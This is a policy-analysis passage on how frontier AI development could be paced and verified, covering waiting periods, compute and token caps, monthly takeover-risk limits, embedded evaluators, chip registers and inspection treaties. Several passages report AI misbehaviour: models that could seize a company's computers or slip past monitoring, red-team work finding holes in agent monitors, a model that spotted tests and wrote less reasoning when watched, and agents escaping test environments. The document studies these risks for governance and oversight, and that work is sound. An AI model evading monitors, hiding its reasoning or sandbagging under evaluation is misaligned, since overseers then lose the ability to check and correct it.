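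Amodei calls the trial a first small step, and competition gives him a reason to keep it small. He describes even a six-week delay as "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It isn't clear that his rivals are waiting. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and its Logan Kilpatrick had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. Häggström replies that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

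The competitive argument explains the 14 days better than the 60 to 90 days. A law would make every American company wait, so none would lose ground to another. Foreign competition would then be the only reason to keep the wait short, and a lead of 6 to 12 months allows a wait of more than 12 days per generation.

Tech Trenches instead complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company keeps to its rule. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, and it is the only source for the original and new pretraining dates. An outside evaluator working inside the company could check some of this. But Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that checking a delay to internal use also requires verified accounts of the company's compute, because staff could run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips. Enforcing a waiting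 period may therefore take almost as much inspection as enforcing a compute cap.

The timing also made people suspicious. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, and its prospectus had already listed the pretraining delay as a risk to investors. The company also kept releasing new model versions to customers that autumn. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences.

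Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, worries that rules only companies with large legal teams can afford to follow will let incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. This seems wrong about the waiting period. A startup that isn't training frontier models would have nothing to wait for, and under the wording of Anthropic's trial, a company that merely catches up with the frontier would not have to wait either, so the burden would fall mostly on the leader.

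Le Pogam's other objection, that the regulator is a single point of failure, is better. He points out that Amodei doesn't explain who would oversee the officials. Officials who can extend the wait "substantially" could use that power against a company they dislike. Congress could prevent the worst abuses by setting a maximum and requiring the same wait for everyone.

### Older models and weaker models

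In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer delay, under which an AI could conduct or assist AI R&D only after nine months, or a similar period, had passed since it finished training. At the end of November 2026, this rule would have left Anthropic's researchers with models such as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The three unreleased models that finished training between July and October would have become available for AI research between April and July 2027.

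A simple formula shows how such a rule works. Suppose that P stands for how much a model can do, and that the speed of research is proportional to the P of the best model allowed to help:

growth of P at time t = r × P(t − L)

Here L is the minimum age and r is the strength of the feedback. P then settles into exponential growth at a rate g that satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

The table gives the resulting doubling times for a slow loop and a fast one.

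| Minimum age | Doubling time, slow loop | Doubling time, fast loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 189 days | 39 days |
| 75 days | 226 days | 66 days |
| 270 days (nine months) | 322 days | 129 days |

Nine months makes the slow loop's doubling time 1.8 times as long and the fast loop's 4.3 times as long. The formula leaves out human researchers and chip shortages, so the real effect would be smaller, but it supports the AI Futures Project's claim that its rule slows progress most in worlds where AI progress would otherwise be fastest and most dangerous. People like Naam, who don't expect a runaway loop, could accept the rule because they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

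The AI Futures Project sees other advantages. The rule delays when AIs can sabotage AI research or align the next model to themselves. The public would also probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, the reverse of what happened at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Society would then have more warning of what AI can do.

Once a new model is public, others can use it for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes between delays on this use that apply only inside the company that built the model and delays that also apply to its customers. If customers are exempt, one lab can do its research with a rival's newest model. If they aren't, a model that writes software for millions of people has to refuse requests for software to train AI, and it can't always identify them. For example, a programmer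 who asks for a faster way to multiply matrices might be training AI or making a video game.

An age rule also excludes some harmless models. A company that trained a new model no stronger than last year's, but at a tenth of the running cost, would still have to wait nine months to use it. To allow for this, elifland and romeo offer a second version of the rule, which permits any model no more capable than those the company had trained nine months ago. This version is fairer, but it requires a capability test instead of just a date.

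A capability limit on research models relies on such tests permanently. The law sets a level, for instance on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and no model above it may help with AI R&D. elifland and romeo call this a freeze. Unlike a capability ceiling, it lets companies build and sell stronger models. Its effect is also more drastic than that of an age rule, because the models that do the research stop improving. In the fast loop, models would improve about a thousandfold in 300 days without restrictions, but about eightfold if the level were frozen at the start.

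A freeze would be less effective in practice, because companies would give the permitted model better tools and would have a reason to make a strong model score just below the limit. Banning all AI help with AI research would avoid the testing problem but also forbid the mundane uses that Amodei describes.

elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good as age rules and freezes, or slightly better, partly because a cap slows research immediately. Ideally, they would combine a cap with an age rule or a freeze, which has more effect later, when AI does more of the research.

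### Counting tokens

A minimum age or a freeze limits how good the research models are, but a company can still run as many copies as its chips allow. A token cap would limit the amount of AI work instead. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without a break produces about 130 million a month, so a cap of a trillion tokens a month per company (an invented number) would allow roughly 7,700 such agents.

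Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that would make this kind of cap possible, although they favour a cap on a share of compute. Companies would log the chip-hours of every job and, for inference, the model and the number of tokens. The paper's category of internal inference includes coding agents, evaluations, and the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. A token cap on the whole category would therefore limit training too, and a cap that excluded reinforcement learning would need separate records for it.

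Counting tokens measures how much a model reads and writes, which is only loosely related to how much research it does. For example, an agent might work in 100 steps, adding 1,000 tokens of text at each step and rereading everything before going on. It would produce or receive 100,000 tokens of new text but read about 5 million in total. The company can store and reuse most of the work from earlier readings, so rereading takes little computation. A cap that counts only new text would allow this agent to do about 50 times as much research as the same cap would if it also counted rereading.

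Tokens from different models also aren't equivalent. DeepSeek-V3 needs 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to produce a token, at 2 FLOP for each parameter it uses. A model ten times that size takes ten times as much computation per token and will usually do better work. Under a plain token cap, a company would use its largest and most capable model for everything, which is the opposite of what an age rule is meant to achieve.

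Reasoning makes the count even harder. A model might write 500 or 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it fixes a bug, and the longer attempt is more likely to succeed. A cap that ignores reasoning misses most of the work, but a cap that includes it gives companies a reason to train models that reason in fewer words or in an internal form that produces no text. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading models' written reasoning, so a token cap could make AI research slower and harder to supervise.

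Limiting spending on tokens would not help much. At $10 per million tokens, $1 million buys 100 billion tokens, and it buys a trillion if the price falls to $1. An AI company also sets its own price when it uses its models internally.

Weighting each token by the computation it requires would be better. A cap of 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP a month would allow a trillion tokens from DeepSeek-V3 or 100 billion from the model ten times its size. Internal reasoning would also count, because it uses chips even when it produces no text. The regulator would have to exclude saved results that are reused and add the extra computation that long texts need, or simply measure chip-hours, as Dean and Larsen do.

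At that point the token cap has become a compute cap on one part of R&D. It still usefully supplements a cap on all research compute, because it stops a company from giving its whole allowance to AI researchers and none to its human staff. But it would become less restrictive as models improved. If a new model of the same size solves in 10,000 tokens what used to take 100,000, the company gets ten times as much research from the same allowance. Combining the cap with a freeze would avoid most of this by limiting both the number of AI researchers and their ability.

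Neither kind of counting separates research done by AI from human research done with AI's help. Accepting a suggested line of code uses tokens, as does running a hundred agents overnight. Much of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic comes from people who use AI as a research assistant. Exempting their work from the cap would miss most of the present effect, but including it would require the company to limit even code autocomplete.

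Dean and Larsen's log would record whether an agent started each R&D job, and which one. As a compromise, a regulator could cap the computation in jobs that agents start themselves and leave people's own requests alone. Companies could get around this by paying someone to press a button for every job, so the regulator would also have to limit how many jobs one person can approve in a day.

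## Limits on assessed risk

Regulators care about test scores, chips, tokens and a model's age because these tend to correlate with danger. A government could instead try to limit risk directly by letting a company continue only while independent assessors estimate its risk to be below a set figure. The AI Futures Project thinks this would probably be the ideal kind of regulation, but that it needs more preparation than the other rules and that a government could easily carry it out badly.

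### From a safety case to a number

The usual proposal is for assessors to review a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe enough to answer customers' questions may not be safe enough to work unsupervised on its developer's own servers. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning, with the developer expected to explain why the system is safe enough.

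Suppose a company wants a new model to write research code for a month. It claims that the model won't seize control of the company's computers, and it supports the claim with tests of the model's behaviour, its monitoring and its backups. An assessor could turn this into a number by multiplying:

risk = P(the model attempts it) × P(monitoring misses it) × P(nobody can reverse it)

If one assessor puts these at 20%, 10% and 25%, the risk is 0.5%. A second assessor accepts the first and last figures but thinks a model capable of sabotage would act when monitoring was weakest, so she puts the chance of a miss at 60%, which makes the risk 3%. Under a 1% limit, the company passes with the first assessor and fails with the second, although both read the same evidence.

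The AI Futures Project would therefore use several assessors, each with employee-level access to the company. They would estimate the risk from the company's whole operation over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. If three assessors estimate 0.1%, 0.5% and 4%, an equally weighted average is 1.5%, which is over a 1% limit, but the median is only 0.5%. Averaging gives the most worried assessor a lot of influence, which seems right when the harm is irreversible, but it also means that the choice of assessors and weights largely determines the result. The AI Futures Project would at least use the same weights for every company.

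### One percent a month

The group's illustrative limit is about a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. In its scenario, AI developed at full speed would take 1.5 years to get from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The group supposes that assessors put the chance of takeover at 75% in that case, and that regulation could cut it to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a total risk of 40% works out at roughly 1% each per month.

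If p is the monthly risk at each of n companies, the combined risk after m months is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × m)

For three companies at 1% over 17 months, this is 1 − 0.99^51, or 40%. Other values give quite different totals:

| Monthly risk per company | Companies | Combined risk after 17 months | Combined risk after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 1% | 5 | 57% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 23% | 36% |
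| 0.1% | 3 | 5% | 9% |

The 30-month column shows a problem with the example. A limit of 1% a month adds up to about 40% only if the dangerous period lasts about as long as it would at full speed, but the rule is meant to slow companies down, which would lengthen that period. The group thinks that pacing by the United States alone can add at most a year or so. If the period grew from 18 months to 30, the monthly average would have to fall to about 0.57% to keep the total at 40%. A monthly limit also lets the total rise when new companies enter, because each gets its own 1%. A law could avoid both problems by fixing the total and dividing it among the companies, though they would fight over the shares.

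The formula assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If all three used such similar methods that they would fail in the same month or not at all, the total risk after 17 months would be only 16%. The actual risk is probably between 16% and the formula's result.

The AI Futures Project calls its own limit enormously high and compares it with the one that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, sets for aircraft. The FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project's limit is a 1% chance per month that humanity is permanently disempowered and possibly made extinct. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, that is about 14 in a million per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit.

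It still proposes the limit, arguing that the alternative would probably be worse. A 75% risk over 18 months is about 2.5% a month for each of three companies, so a limit of 1% would cut the monthly risk by more than half. Even 1% might be extremely hard to reach when the technology changes so fast. A company might need plans for handling a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model that tries to get unmonitored access to the company's data center. It would also have to convince the assessors that staff would follow those plans.

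So the 1% is an estimate of what one country could achieve, and has little to do with what people would find acceptable. The group would tighten the limit if China regulated too and relax it if China sped up. An international agreement could provide years or decades of extra time, and could presumably set a much lower limit. A 40% chance of losing everything is a terrible result for a safety law, so anyone who shares the group's view of the risk has a strong reason to want an international agreement first.

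The same limit would have a very different effect if the assessor thought the risk was smaller. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), a safety lead at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. If an assessor took 10% as the total for the same three companies and 18 months, each company's risk at full speed would be about 0.2% a month, and the limit would restrict none of them.

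### What a risk limit rewards

Suppose a company can choose between two training methods, one of which is much safer but ten times less efficient. It would make far less progress with the safer method under a compute cap. Under a risk limit, however, it may need the safer method to be allowed to continue, and the AI Futures Project thinks companies would have a reason to adopt such methods together.

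Several less dramatic choices could also lower a company's assessed risk, though they do not help it meet a limit on chips or test scores. Developers can avoid penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, since penalties may teach it to hide its plans. They can also pay for more monitoring, restrict what information passes between AI agents, or give a named employee the power to withdraw a model that misbehaves. A company over the risk limit can choose the cheapest remedy, which may be to withdraw one bad model and continue the rest of its work.

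A risk limit should also slow companies at a better time than a constant cap on research compute, which adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when moving fast is more dangerous and the available models are good enough to help with safety research. Under a risk limit, companies could advance quickly through the safer stages before then.

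An exception is that if companies can't protect their models from theft or copying, it may be better to spend the time at lower capability levels, where there is less worth stealing. A risk assessment that covers one company for one month could easily leave out what a foreign rival might do with that company's model two years later.

### Estimates without a track record

All these advantages depend on the estimates being roughly right, which is very hard to check. Aircraft engineers can study past crashes and test parts until they fail. Nobody has data on AI takeovers, and waiting to collect it would mean allowing the takeovers that the limits are meant to prevent.

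A long period without a disaster wouldn't be strong evidence that the risk assessments were right either, because years could pass without one even if the assessments were too low by a factor of ten. With three companies, the chance of getting through 17 months without a disaster is 95% if the true risk at each is 0.1% a month, 60% if it is 1%, and 27% if it is 2.5%.

The event is also hard to define. The AI Futures Project points out that AI might gain power in many small steps. A threshold such as a billion deaths is clear, but governments might have lost the ability to intervene long before then. An earlier threshold, such as the moment when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data center, is more useful but vaguer, and people may disagree about whether it belongs in the law. If one assessor estimates the risk at 0.5% and another at 3%, they may have different events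 in mind.

Existing assessments provide little basis for a limit on risk. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's risk report on AI companies contains no quantitative estimates of risk. The testers of GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

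A law would have to specify what happens when an assessor can't estimate a model's risk. The safest rule would count the model as failing, which would also give companies a reason to build models that outsiders can examine. But if assessors knew that saying "I don't know" would lead to a company being shut down, some would report numbers they didn't believe.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that mature methods for assessing AI risk could easily take decades to develop, and recommended that companies try rough ones early and keep revising them. This is good advice for practising risk assessment, but it is less reassuring as the basis for a limit on extinction risk, because a flawed first version might leave no chance to revise it.

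Assessors could build a partial track record on smaller events by publishing monthly forecasts of how likely each company's agents are to escape a test environment or attack an outside system, both of which happened in 2026. The government could then give more weight to the assessors who forecast these incidents well. The AI Futures Project already wants limits at several levels of harm, from catastrophes up to extinction, and the lower levels would provide some evidence of forecasting skill. Being good at predicting escapes and attacks may not carry over to predicting a takeover, but these forecasts would still be a better test than none.

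The group's main answer to the problem would be to start with a pause or shares of compute, which auditors can check by counting, and move to a risk limit once competent assessors exist. Companies could help by telling assessors more about safety incidents and about whether they train models to appear safer than they are.

### Pressure on the assessors

A frontier company stands to lose billions if its risk estimate comes out at 1.2% instead of 0.9%, so it will send its best people to argue about monitoring. The AI Futures Project concedes that building an institution that withstands this kind of pressure is difficult. Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. They were paid by the issuers of mortgage securities, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

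thezvi has a more recent example. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 alongside the policy it really follows, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real" if they have to. He supports independently audited risk reports, but wants to know who the auditors would be and what would give the reports force.

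Assessors also need enough staff to finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, must evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the evaluator's capacity limits how effective such a check can be. It thinks a government-run assessment could be faster than creating a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier companies to cover. A monthly risk limit would need far more capacity than a check before each release. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks, long enough for two monthly limits to pass.

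Government assessors might rate companies on political grounds. If assessors rated a company at 2% because the president disliked its chief executive, the company would have great trouble proving it, because a risk estimate is a judgement. Abuse of a compute cap is easier to prove. The cap applies to every frontier company in the same way, and if an official takes a bribe to ignore a violation, investigators can compare the records with the rule. The AI Futures Project accepts that a risk limit is more vulnerable to this kind of abuse than its other proposals. Written reasons, a right of appeal and a mix of government and private assessors would help somewhat, but an appeal court would have no better way to measure the risk than the assessors had.

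The monthly period gives little incentive for long-term research. An extra monitor lowers next month's risk figure, while a three-year project to understand how models form goals may not. The group admits this weakness too. The obvious remedy is to keep a minimum share of compute for safety research alongside the risk limit.

### Blocking powers and earned compute

Most related proposals do not set a numerical limit on risk. In his November 2026 principles, Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess risk when they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they release one, and to disclose serious incidents (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*). The authorities could block training, internal use or release under clear procedures if the risk to society was unacceptable. One part of the risk, how well companies protect their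 models' weights, is fairly easy to test, and Amodei suggests using simulated cyberattacks to do so (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

This goes well beyond what Amodei asked for in June, which was a power to block or reverse releases, modelled on agencies like the FAA (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warned against overly broad regulatory power. Extending the power to training and internal use makes sense after a summer of incidents involving unreleased models, but it gives officials more discretion, and a limit of "unacceptable" risk is even easier to interpret loosely than a limit of 1%. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how the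 company would find this out.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that safety cases should come before frontier training. Before training is the right time to ask for one, because a model can't escape before it exists, but it is also when the developer has the least evidence. The developer has to argue from older models and from its plans for stopping the run if the new model turns out more capable or less controllable than expected.

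Calero doubts that anyone can define "safe enough" in regulation. Experts disagree about whether the main danger is an AI takeover, a gradual loss of human influence or a concentration of power, and about what would protect people from any of these. He therefore relies mainly on his cap on research compute. Companies with an approved safety case get a higher cap, which gives companies a commercial reason to invest in safety research.

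An assessor's mistake would do less damage under this arrangement. If the assessor rejects a good case, the company keeps its ordinary research budget and can try again, so nobody has to close a laboratory over a disputed probability. If the assessor accepts a bad case, the company does more research than it should, but only up to the higher cap.

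## How compliance could be checked

All these rules depend on figures that come mostly from the regulated company. An outsider has to check whether the company's records are accurate and complete, and completeness is usually harder to establish. An auditor can test every model on the company's list without learning that the company has another one.

The evidence differs from line to line:

- Capability ceilings and speed limits require access to the models themselves, including unreleased and half-trained ones, and permission to train them further in case they are hiding skills.
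- Training caps require a count of the company's chips and logs of its large jobs, so that auditors can add up successive runs on the same model.
- Research caps require an account of every chip-hour the company uses, including hours on rented chips.
- Waiting periods, age rules and token caps require records of which model did each piece of work and what the work was for.
- Limits on assessed risk require all of this, plus information about safeguards and incidents.

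A government can order a company on its own territory to hand over its records, and it can question the staff under oath and imprison those who lie. It can't do this to a rival state, which may itself be behind the violation and will suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Checks between rival states therefore have to rely less on what people say and more on chips, buildings and cables.

### Evaluators inside the company

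Embedded evaluators already exist. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions to METR's findings but can't veto them, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what they cover.

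This kind of access suits a waiting period quite well, because evaluators can ask the people around them which model they use. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It is less useful for a compute cap. To estimate a training run's FLOP with the usual rule of thumb, METR would need the number of parameters the model uses per token, which is part of the architecture. To confirm that a job served a customer, it might need some customer data. A law would have to give auditors this information or let them work from chip-hours.

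Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike banks, though, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who inspects them, and Reuters reports that experts worry about this. Both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Most evaluators get less than METR does. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

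Outside reviewers can find weak arguments. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because the report drew on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it poor evidence about the overall level of risk. But reviewers need the raw records behind a report to find a false figure.

Those records can be wrong even if the company is honest. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. In October another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. If an agent can get around the monitoring, a clean log doesn't prove that a forbidden model did no research.

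### What employees know

Staff can report things that never appear in a log. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. The idea works best when many people have to know about the violation. If n people know and each has a chance q of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is

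1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows a secret has a 3% chance of revealing it within a year (q = 3%), a secret shared by 50 people has a 78% chance of coming out that year, compared with 14% for one shared by five. This assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues usually don't. A large secret training run needs engineers, electricians and accountants, while breaching a waiting period might take only two researchers with a login. AI agents will probably reduce the number of people who have to know about any project.

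California's SB 53 already protects some AI employees who report serious dangers, and IFP wants Congress to pass nationwide protections. Whistleblowers are much less dependable between rival states. An engineer who exposes a secret government project to a foreign inspector may face a treason charge, and a treaty can do little to protect someone still in the country.

### Subtracting customer inference

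Auditors could estimate a company's research compute by subtracting the compute used for customer inference from the company's total. They would work out the total from the number of chips and their running hours, and customer inference from bills and server logs. Because the estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, a small percentage error in either one could make it badly wrong.

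Under the AI Futures shares, a company with a million chips must use 700,000 for customer inference and may use 50,000 to make models more capable. If it overstates customer inference by 5%, it can secretly use roughly 35,000 additional chips for research, which would put its total about 70% over the legal limit.

Auditors could not detect this from token counts alone. They might know how many tokens customers bought and assume that the chips do useful work at 20% of their theoretical speed. If the company has secretly raised this to 30%, it needs only about 467,000 chips instead of 700,000 to serve the same customers, which leaves 233,000 for other work. The auditors therefore need logs for individual chips and a way to match a sample of jobs to real customers. The AI Futures Project proposes giving them the same access as privileged employees so that they can make these checks. Companies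 already keep billing records and job logs, but no public authority checks them against a research cap.

### Counting the chips

Any check on total compute starts with knowing how many chips there are. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the items that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He would start with domestic rules and later have an international agency monitor them. A register of chips would work roughly like this:

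1. The manufacturer gives each advanced chip a unique number and reports who bought it.
2. The owner reports where the chip is and records every later sale or move.
3. Data centres send auditors regular, anonymised reports of how much their chips are working.
4. Inspectors pick entries at random and check that those chips are where the register puts them.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample of those registered, but they can't find unregistered chips this way. If 1% of the registered chips are missing from their racks, an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, since 0.99^300 is about 5%.

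Belfield also describes how the auditor could check the usage reports by sending a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing. Both the puzzle and a full international register are only proposals so far. IFP is still recommending that the US government keep track of who buys American chips.

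### Undeclared data centres

Once chips are no longer on the register, inspectors have to look for the data centres that house them. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The table compares these sizes with three possible training caps, using their assumption that each chip does 8-bit arithmetic at half its theoretical speed.

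| H100s in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 117 days |

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is therefore much easier to enforce than the MIRI cap of 10^24. To break Aguirre's cap within a few months, a developer would need a data centre so large that it would be hard to hide from satellites, whereas a cluster small enough to escape notice could break the MIRI cap in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues set their limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s partly because a cluster that size would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They expect even that limit to be hard to enforce.

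The smallest cluster that inspectors need to find also shrinks as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four and 140 in six. If it falls to a sixth each year, the project will take fewer than 80 chips after four years. Finding such projects could be easy when a treaty takes effect and nearly impossible before the end of the decade.

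If inspectors account for 99.9% of the chips in a country that has 10 million, the 10,000 they miss are still enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share, and that a register of newly made chips is not enough.

### What a declared chip is doing

Inspectors may know where a chip is but not what it is being used for, because the same hardware can run an existing model for customers or train a forbidden one. Inside one country, auditors can read the job logs, but a rival state will want evidence that the owner can't easily fake.

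*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* propose network taps, devices that record the data passing through a data centre's cables. The procedure goes like this:

1. The tap records the data and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record.
2. The inspectors receive the signed hash, while the data centre's owner keeps the data.
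3. Later, the inspectors choose some records at random. The owner has to produce them, and they have to match the hashes.
4. A computer with no outside connection repeats those jobs and compares the results.
5. Only an answer in a format that both sides agreed in advance leaves the room.

If inspectors repeat a sample of the recorded jobs and the results match, the sampled outputs probably came from the declared model. Sampling should catch a large training run, which would affect a large share of the records, but it is much worse at catching small amounts of hidden work. If one record in a million is false, inspectors need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of finding one. Repeating a job shows which program ran, but not whether an unfamiliar program counts as training, so the two sides would probably need a list of approved models and software.

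Ordinary networks have long used taps, but nobody has yet shown that taps can verify AI work at a frontier data centre with a hostile owner. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, calls for demonstrations and pilots, beginning with an inference-only retrofit.

Hardware can be used to slow training as well as to make it detectable. When thousands of chips train one model together, they constantly exchange updates to its parameters, while chips that answer customers mostly send and receive text. Engineers could remove the fast links between racks and limit the rest to, say, 10 megabytes a second, though data centres of this kind have only been proposed. At that speed, an update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. Some training methods need far less communication, but nobody has measured how well they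 work across thousands of racks, so the real slowdown is uncertain. The restriction also wouldn't stop somebody from using the model's answers as training data elsewhere.

Attestation uses a secret key inside the chip to sign statements about its software or location. To check the location, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away, because light travels 300 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. But if someone extracts the key, another machine can sign in the chip's place.

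Some chips already have these security features, but probably none that would withstand a determined government. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that secure versions will take two to five years to develop, with weaker ones available in months. Building enough new chips with these features might take another four years. The researchers think retrofitting old chips could take only one or two years, provided inspectors already know where they are.

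Zero-knowledge proofs would let an owner prove mathematically that an output came from a declared model, without revealing the model. They are at an early experimental stage for large models, and a proof can take around a million times as much computation as the work it covers. At that rate, a data centre that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove about one step in a billion. This may be enough to catch large violations if inspectors choose the steps at random. However, a small error in a proof system can allow false statements to be proved.

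### Keeping other people's secrets

Every compliance check creates an opportunity to steal secrets. An evaluator at an AI company may learn methods that are valuable to rivals, and a foreign inspector might see military work. An evaluator that works with several companies is an especially attractive target. METR limits staff logins to phishing-resistant methods, allows only approved programs on its computers, and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to access (METR 2026). Even so, it disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and systematically probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes that they got no sensitive information.

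Technical designs protect large amounts of data better than small amounts. Suppose the sealed computer that repeats jobs can leak at most 1,000 bits a second. Smuggling out a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, but a page of text explaining a new training method would take less than half a minute. Leaking a training method is the worst kind of leak for a treaty meant to slow AI down, because the method makes every undeclared cluster more useful.

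### Two schemes for rival states

The MIRI draft treaty relies mainly on inspectors. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, listing its location, serial numbers and connections, and move it to a declared site if necessary. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction. Before a monitored training run, the developer would show inspectors all its code and training data. Inspectors could treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. The United States and China would also keep using their own satellites and spies.

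Scher and colleagues note that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 facilities. These precedents show that rivals will accept foreign inspectors at very sensitive sites. They are less helpful for working out how to tell what a chip is doing, because a chip, unlike a missile, can switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one in seconds.

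The draft also allows challenge inspections, visits to places where a country suspects a violation. The council that approves them initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own soil. Blocking one would look suspicious, but the other country would still have no proof of a violation.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful about technology. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware and a data centre, checked by both sides, that can analyse evidence without exposing it. In August 2026 IFP was still recommending that the United States set up a consortium to develop such tools, build test facilities and construct a first fully verifiable data centre.

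AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China, depends heavily on technology like this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all the old ones, and put them in data centres that both could audit. Each could also destroy the other's compute if the deal collapsed.

A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* accepts that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible, but objects that it has no procedure for deciding what to do with the evidence. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Regulators disagree about whether this is safe, and the two presidents settle it by bargaining and threatening each other. The critic contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar gives a fairly clear sign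 that missiles are on their way. There is no such sign when experts disagree about whether some research is dangerous, so a government might reasonably hesitate to put its data centres at a rival's mercy.

One of the scenario's authors replies that even this loose arrangement would be better than no agreement, and invites better suggestions. That addresses the claim that the deal would be worthless, but not the worry that neither country would sign it. Clear numerical limits would help, since both sides could refer to the same records when they disagree about a FLOP count.

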